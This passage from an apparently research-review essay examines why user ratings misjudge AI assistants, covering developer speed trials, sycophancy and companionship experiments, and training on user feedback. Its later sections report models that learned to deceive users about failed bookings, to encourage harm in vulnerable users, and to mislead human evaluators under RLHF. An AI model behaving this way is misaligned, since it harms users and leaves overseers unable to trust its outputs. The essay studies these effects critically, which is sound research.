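The gap is between two kinds of self-report, because the measured times also came from the developers. After each task, they recorded how long it had taken. After the whole trial, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed, which required them to imagine doing the same tasks with AI instead of without it, or the reverse. Random assignment allowed the researchers to estimate the effect by comparing the logged times for tasks done with and without AI.

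Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. If it did, they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, or valued the ease for its own sake, which would be a real benefit that completion times don't measure.

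In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed the trial's public data. The original 95 per cent confidence interval for the extra time developers took with AI was 2 to 39 per cent. Another method, designed for small numbers of participants, gave an interval from just below zero to 42 per cent, so it is less certain that AI slowed these developers down than the headline result suggests. But they believed AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time, and a saving that large is well outside both intervals.

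Lijo also calculated the share of tasks on which AI could have saved time. Because developers did each task only once, with or without AI, the data are consistent with any share from 3 to 82 per cent. A developer who remembered a particular task going faster with AI may have been right about that task, even though tasks took longer with AI on average.

A user who judges an AI tool by speed alone can have good reason to be pleased with it even when the results are worse. Lijo recalculated figures from an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 per cent got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, but 60 per cent were right. By Lijo's calculation, the 11.5 minutes saved were worth it only if a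 wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

### The 2026 follow-up

The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, recruiting ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks that allowed AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

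METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

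The missing tasks were probably the ones AI would have helped with most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimate. It plans to try other designs, including shorter trials with higher pay and experiments in which everyone gets the same task.

Given the follow-up, developers who now feel faster probably are, but it doesn't show that their estimates of how much faster have become accurate. METR still warns that self-reported speedups can be quite unreliable.

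Self-reports also depend on the question. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers and distinguished between speed and value. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten works ten times faster, but the gain in value is much smaller if they would never have spent ten hours on it. According to Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling*, an article on an investors' website, the median worker reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in value. The article gives a response rate of about 2 per cent, so people with a strong interest in AI tools may be over-represented.

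### Why errors go unnoticed

Confident wording changes how people judge an answer. Hosking and colleagues tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by generating answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness affected which errors they reported. Factual errors and inconsistency also had too little effect on overall preference scores.

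This can distort a comparison even when annotators mark errors individually. Suppose two models, one hesitant and one confident, each make 20 factual errors in 100 answers. If annotators notice 12 of the hesitant model's errors but only 6 of the confident model's, the confident one will seem to make half as many errors. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, which could worsen this problem.

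Another possibility is that people don't look for errors at all. Lijo models someone who receives a draft and decides how long to check it. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, and q̂ the share that the person expects. If there is an error, finding it takes T minutes on average. Fixing it costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. The best checking time, given what the person believes, is

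$$V = T \ln\frac{\hat q}{q^{*}}, \qquad q^{*} = \frac{T}{c - R}$$

where q* is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. The share of drafts that still contain an error afterwards is q·e^(−V/T).

In Lijo's example, R is 10 minutes and c is 600. The table applies the formulas to drafts of which 10 per cent contain an error:

| Average time to find an error | Error rate the person expects | Minutes spent checking | Drafts with an error left |
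|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 0.8% |
| 5 minutes | 1% (too trusting) | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| 1 minute | 10% (correct) | 4.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 minute | 1% (too trusting) | 1.8 | 1.7% |

When errors take five minutes to find, the trusting person saves about 11.5 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. Once the time lost to those errors is included, the trusting person loses 33.5 minutes per draft on average. A rating given when the draft is finished will reflect the time saved but not the time lost later. If confident wording makes people expect fewer errors, it could have the same effect.

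The model also implies that an explanation could help or harm. If it leads the reader to the relevant evidence, it shortens T and makes errors easier to catch. If it only makes the answer sound well founded, the reader expects fewer errors and is less likely to check. Copilot's citation of the password file could have led a reader to open the file and see that it was about resetting passwords, or to take the precise reference as a sign that Copilot had already checked. Lijo cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake.

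Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, instead of people. It received short reports containing nine financial figures and could look up each one in the companies' accounts. According to its instructions, a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error meant losing 10 hours. In one test, 30 per cent of the reports contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave this rate, the reviewer missed no errors. When they gave the rate as 3 per cent, it looked up no figures for 29 of 40 reports, and 22.5 per cent of the reports kept a wrong figure.

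Every time the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the figure. It missed the other errors because it hadn't looked up the lines that exposed them. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. An AI reviewer that follows costs written into its instructions may behave very differently from a person. But the experiment separates failing to look from failing to recognise an error, which most studies of users' ratings can't do.

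### When people's judgements match results

The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time AI had saved, but their judgement was generally reasonable. Their forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the logged time on tasks where they could use AI, and 0.59 on tasks where they couldn't. They logged the times themselves, so the forecasts may have influenced the logs a little. They also rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, and merged code in these projects rarely contained mistakes.

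Feedback probably explains much of the difference. Tests and colleagues' reviews expose bad code, but a developer who finishes a task with an AI tool learns only how long it took, not how long it would have taken without the tool. They can therefore use the tool for months without learning whether their estimate of its effect on their speed is accurate.

Expertise seems to help less when such feedback is missing. The economists and machine-learning experts had detailed information about METR's trial, but their forecasts were even further from the result than the developers'. Participants in the Copilot study had relevant degrees and software jobs, but deciding whether an unfamiliar medical system complies with a privacy law requires more than knowing how to program.

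Access to the evidence may not be enough either. The people who accepted false requirements could see the linked code, but had to work out what it did and whether it covered everything in the requirement. People can check a figure much more quickly against the one line of a company's accounts that contains it.

These studies didn't vary expertise, feedback and ease of checking separately, so they can't show how much each one matters. A new version of the Copilot experiment could test the effect of feedback alone by showing some programmers the experts' answer after each requirement. If lack of feedback is the problem, those programmers should start to rate wrong assessments lower than correct ones. If their ratings fell equally for both, that would only show that they had become more suspicious.

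## Experiments and trials on agreeable and companionable assistants

People can check some of an assistant's answers by running code or trying a recipe, but someone who asks whether to apologise to a friend may never learn what the better answer was. They will also probably enjoy hearing that they did nothing wrong. To find out whether people approve of assistants that leave them worse off, researchers have given some participants an agreeable or affectionate assistant and others a cooler one. They then compared how participants rated the assistants with how the participants' judgement, relationships and wellbeing changed.

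### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members judge who was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in all 2,000 posts.

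For the advice requests and harmful acts, an LLM judge sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated

$$\text{action endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that explicitly affirm the action}}{\text{replies that explicitly affirm or reject it}}$$

On the advice requests, human replies endorsed the user 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". The researchers plot this as a difference from the human rate, so it probably means 48 percentage points higher, which would put the models at about 87 per cent. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts and sided with 51 per cent of the posters the forum had blamed. The headline figure, that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than humans do, seems to be the average of 48, 47 and 51.

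The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The endorsement rate excludes replies that take no explicit side. For the typical model, it covers only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, so the 87 per cent applies to less than a third of the replies. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern when they count the other replies in various ways. On the Reddit posts, the models could answer only with a verdict, and random guesses would have favoured half of the posters. The 51 per cent therefore shows that models often fail to tell people they are in the wrong, but not that they lean towards the user. The tests date from March to August 2025,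 and newer models may behave differently.

### Discussing a conflict with an agreeable assistant

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to approve or disapprove of their actions.

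Participants rated the reply, how right they had been, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the estimated difference in ratings between the agreeing and disagreeing conditions, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, repeat (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
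| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the agreeing assistant 6 to 9 per cent more, both in the first experiment and when they discussed their own conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an agreeing one.

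In the repeat experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and gave its replies lower ratings, but the replies affected their judgement just as much. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. In an earlier version of the paper, released in 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that participants who discussed their own conflicts were about as likely to mention the agreeing assistant's objectivity as the disagreeing one's.

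Agreement may not have caused the whole difference. The disagreeing version of GPT-4o was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it was biased too. Judging from the published percentages, average willingness to repair was about 4.9 after disagreement and 4.4 after agreement. Because the experiment had no neutral group, it can't show whether agreement lowered willingness, criticism raised it, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral group because people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

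Also, no outsider judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

### Three weeks of agreement

Later experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral assistant. GPT-4o wrote its replies, and a second pass removed any validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, talking once to a sycophantic assistant about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that some of the effect they found came from the disapproving assistant.

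In the three-week main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose most of the topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that easy approval could do harm. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations.

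Users of the sycophantic assistant felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The difference is 0.20 standard deviations (Cohen's d). A randomly chosen user of the neutral assistant would be more satisfied with those interactions than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

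Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic assistant raised the standard by which users judged their friends and family. People who used the neutral assistant felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. This gap was only 0.13 points among those who used the sycophantic assistant, and a statistical analysis attributed 41 per cent of the drop in social satisfaction to the smaller gap. However, the researchers randomised which assistant people used, not the size of the gap, so other events could have affected both the gap and satisfaction. For example, someone who had quarrelled with a friend that week might report a smaller gap and less satisfaction, whatever the assistant had written.

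The trial also found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by them, or their intellectual humility. People without an assistant completed only the first and last surveys, and the researchers report the drop in social satisfaction only relative to the neutral assistant. Sycophancy may therefore have made people less satisfied, or neutral conversations may have made them more satisfied.

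### Liking less and wanting more

An assistant can be sycophantic, and it can also seek a relationship with its user, for instance by joking, claiming to have feelings or asking to hear more about the user's life. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people come to want such an assistant even as they like it less, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction.

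They controlled the behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers v that represents relationship-seeking inside the model. While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of v to its internal activations h:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

At λ = 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it is very warm and personal, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. Unlike an instruction, the vector lets the researchers set the model's warmth precisely, and users can't easily override that setting through conversation.

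In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or public policy. After each conversation, they rated the assistant from 0 to 100. In the first session, users found the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). The ratings then fell by 0.17 points a session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so the lead in session s was about

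$$11 - 0.36\,(s - 1)$$

By session 20, it had fallen to about 4 points. If the trend had continued, it would have disappeared about 12 sessions later, but the trial ended before then.

The researchers measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Users of the warm versions averaged 6 points higher, and their sadness grew slightly faster. At the end of the month, their interest in future AI companionship was also almost 6 points higher.

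Kirk and colleagues also found that liking fell while wanting rose for 23 per cent of participants, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependence. The warm versions produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 users, an increase of about 4 percentage points. For 45 per cent of participants, liking and wanting rose together, as one would expect with something people simply enjoy.

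Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose with every version, including the cold ones, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. When given the option, 44 per cent of participants also spent a little extra time saying goodbye to the assistant. This was a choice rather than a rating, but the rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions overall, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. People may have said goodbye out of politeness, or because they were sorry to finish a month-long study.

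Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth level of about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28.

### Effects on wellbeing

After four weeks, users of the warm and cold versions had the same average emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This result rules out all but very small average effects of relationship-seeking over that period. It is weaker evidence about people in crisis, because the sample represented the general population.

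People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to an assistant only once. The policy group was better off than these people, and the emotional group was about the same. Daily emotional conversations may therefore have done no harm, but taken time from something more useful. However, the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies, so other differences between the groups could explain this.

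OpenAI and MIT ran a similar trial of ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 for completing the study, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

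People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone who broke up with a partner in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result.

The random assignments had much smaller effects. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, users of the two voices ended 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than users of text, and people who had personal conversations ended 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own topics. The personal group was also slightly less dependent on ChatGPT, so loneliness and dependence can move in opposite directions.

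Even these estimates may make the voices look better than they are, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for daily use, which the voices increased. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If longer use makes people lonelier, the adjustment removes that harm from the comparison.

Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, as did time spent with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

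That trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, good or bad. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. With about 92 in each, the trial would usually have missed anything smaller than about 0.4.

### People who notice, and people who want warmth

Many users notice sycophancy and dislike it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments posted to a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Some users recognised stock compliments such as "Beautiful" at the start of an answer. Others compared ChatGPT with rival assistants, or asked the same question from opposite sides to see whether the answer changed. One user, who relied on ChatGPT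 for a start-up, deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found it supported them all.

These users show that people can detect sycophancy, but not how common this is. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so people who had never noticed it were unlikely to appear. Compliments are also easier to spot than a one-sided account of a quarrel, so someone who is annoyed by "Great question!" may still accept the advice that follows.

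Other users in the study wanted affirmation, especially those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing all such behaviour could deprive these people of support. Comfort can itself be a benefit, and an assistant can acknowledge that someone is hurt without agreeing that their sister is to blame. But some users on the forum worried that isolated people were also the most likely to become dependent on validation.

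People's preferences vary in experiments too. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6 per cent, well above the third expected by chance, but 45.4 per cent chose one of the others. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

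In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the common ways of measuring sycophancy, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" to see whether it abandons a correct answer. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the behaviour. They argue that researchers who don't measure this should use a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias", because sycophancy implies an attempt to please someone.

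The criticism applies to the endorsement rates of the 11 models, which come from an LLM judge, but less to the trials. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how much their assistant had validated and challenged them, to check that people could tell the versions apart. But asking people isn't enough, because many of Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook agreement for objectivity. Test scores can measure whether a model gave in, and users can report how that felt, but neither establishes whether it did any harm.

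### Asking now, asking later, and measuring the outcome

The timing and wording of a question can change which assistant looks better. The table shows the difference that the more agreeable or warmer assistant made in three of the trials.

| Trial and comparison | Rating at first | Rating at the end | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: agreeing or disagreeing, own conflict | Quality +0.46 out of 7 | Not measured | Willingness to repair −0.49 out of 7 |
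| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic or neutral | More understood by the assistant | Lead had grown after three weeks | Satisfaction with other people −0.19 out of 7 |
| Kirk and colleagues: warm or cold | Engaging +11 out of 100 | Engaging +4 after a month | Emotional health 0.00 standard deviations |

A company that compared Kirk and colleagues' versions after one session would overestimate how much more engaging people would find the warm ones a month later. It could correct this by collecting ratings later, but that would not have helped in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, where users felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant while reporting less satisfaction with the people around them. Later ratings are better evidence of lasting appeal, but users may still not know what the assistant has changed.

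Asking users a different question, such as how helpful the assistant was, can help, but not reliably. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the warm and cold versions as almost equally helpful (0.22 points apart out of 100), which fits the lack of any difference in emotional health. But Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful.

These results are group averages, so they don't show that the people who liked an assistant most were the ones it harmed most. But they still pose a problem for a company choosing which version to release. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the version with the higher quality rating was also the one that left people less willing to make up.

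### Training for wellbeing instead of approval

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would explain its objections, and the user could overrule it.

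They give the example of someone who repeatedly asks whether a love interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time, and a rater would probably approve. After several weeks, the same answer may be keeping the person from facing the truth, but ordinary RLHF would never penalise it, because raters judge one reply at a time.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal. The one that needs the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. Developers could also train a model to predict outcomes from part of a conversation. The option that needs the most resources is to follow up with users and compare whole conversations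 by how much users later regret them.

The trials suggest that this could take many participants and a lot of time. By the formula above, detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations takes about 400 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.06 takes about 4,400. Researchers need fewer people if they also use participants' starting scores. Training would require many such comparisons, and each would take weeks, whereas preference votes arrive in seconds.

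Critics might also object that follow-up surveys threaten privacy, or that a company should not decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already shape users' lives without saying so when they optimise for engagement, and that an optional mode with a published goal would at least be open to inspection. They accept that defaults and labels can still steer people.

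Ibrahim and colleagues are less confident in user choice. Most of their participants chose sycophancy when they could pick between styles, so the researchers expect that preventing harm will depend mainly on changing the models. A coaching mode might attract mostly people who already welcome criticism. A company could test the effect of offering the mode by making it available to a random half of its users and comparing wellbeing between the two halves, including users who never switch it on.

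## Training experiments that reward user approval

User approval is much quicker to collect than evidence of wellbeing. Researchers have trained models on approval in experiments to find out what else the models learn. The two best-known studies date from 2024 and used models with at most 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Later work has supported some of their findings and cast doubt on others.

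### A model trained on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers labelled the highest-rated conversations thumbs up and the lowest-rated ones thumbs down. They then trained the model to make thumbs-up answers more likely and thumbs-down answers less likely, and used the updated model in the next round. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from ratings of individual answers, so it suits thumbs data, which lack the paired answers that RLHF normally needs.

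Language models played the users in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
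| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking it | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model gave mostly sound answers, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

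Every user in these runs rewarded harm, but many people in a real therapy-style conversation would prefer an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-style setting with only a small share of vulnerable users. Even when these users made up 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by background information in the prompt, which implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Other differences between the groups also worked, even without explicit signs of gullibility.

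An invented example shows why training can teach a model to treat vulnerable users differently even if they are only 2 per cent of users. Suppose vulnerable users approve of 90 per cent of encouraging answers and 30 per cent of cautious ones, and these rates are reversed for everyone else. A model that encourages everyone gets approval 31.2 per cent of the time, and one that is cautious with everyone gets it 88.8 per cent of the time. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users gets 90 per cent. Training favours this last model because it gains 1.2 points over the cautious one without losing any approval from the other 98 per cent of users.

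A model that knows nothing about its paid annotators can only learn what works on annotators in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves, and a product with memory may keep that information.

### What the safeguards changed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

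Next, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of the filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

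Standard tests mostly missed the harmful behaviour. Even when every user had rewarded harm, scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark often didn't change. When only 2 per cent of users had rewarded it, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harm. An LLM judge could recognise open encouragement of drug use but was less reliable on subtle steering. The judge also needed conversations like those used in training, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

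Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had not included written reasoning.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later trained models to win over simulated audiences and found that gains in sales, votes and engagement came with more deception and disinformation. The result supports the general pattern, but the audiences were again language models.

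### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the other study from that year, used real people as evaluators. Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, while Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs. The evaluators judged each model's work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

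For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of two or three simple tests per program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
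|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows the false-positive rate, which covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases.

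The table also shows where the extra approval came from. An extra approval of a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while an extra approval of a right answer raises approval and lowers errors. If correctness stayed exactly the same, then

$$\Delta(\text{wrong answers approved}) = \frac{\Delta(\text{approval}) + \Delta(\text{errors})}{2}$$

with all three as shares of all answers. By this formula, wrong answers account for about 8.4 of the 9.4 points in the first row and practically all of the 14.3 points in the third. In the second row, people approved more wrong answers (10.8 points) and fewer right ones (4.8 points).

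The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the programs written after training, spending longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540 for those written before) and writing more tests. But those programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even when they were wrong. In the question task, the model's arguments became more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One reply supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

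### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this effect came from flaws in the experiment. (Carroll also helped to lead the study of simulated thumbs.) They found that the code cut the texts so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the text. The model being trained could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score little except how convincing the argument sounded. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

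They then repeated the version with Arena votes, but used the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full text and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward increased. Most of the improvement came from the full text. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

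According to the critics, Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of the design, since human evaluators often lack information too. But the original paper doesn't mention it, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid it. The result is poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but better evidence of what can happen when the reward model can't check an answer, as expected from Lang and colleagues' theory.

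The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, the second question experiment or the programming experiment. The code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, unreadable ones. The programming result is less doubtful than the result for questions, but it still needs to be replicated.

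### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

Most models are released without copies from earlier in training, so researchers can't tell which stage made them sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) whose developers had published a copy after each stage. The study tested whether each copy gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and flattered or validated people who asked for advice.

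The models were already sycophantic before preference training. In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the model's sycophancy score before this training was at least 92 per cent of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

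Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, teaches a model to imitate example answers. It raised scores on the advice test from 41–53 per cent to 75–84 per cent, but lowered them on the pressure test. The example answers may have introduced sycophancy indirectly, if an assistant trained on human preferences had written them. OLMo 3 also agreed with users' opinions more after its final stage (93.5 per cent, up from 81.8), although that stage rewards answers that a program can verify, not answers that people like.

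The older evidence is also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early study found sycophancy in models before any preference training, but that the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. It also cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

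These results don't contradict the experiments with simulated thumbs. The open models learned from prepared sets of preferences, while Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained their model on simulated users' reactions to its latest answers, and designed most of those users to reward harm. The amplification theorems also predict a mixture of rises and falls if preferences favour agreement on only some prompts. Developers who wanted to remove sycophancy would have to check the example answers they train on as well as the votes.

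### Learning from real conversations

Liu and colleagues trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on what real users wrote in response to a model's answers, which none of the studies above did. The reactions came from public chat logs. They first used KTO to promote answers that users had praised and discourage those they had criticised. They then tried supervised fine-tuning on new answers from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, which either answered the original prompt from scratch or rewrote the old answer to address the user's complaint.

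The table shows the results for conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests. An LLM judge scored the responses to both.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
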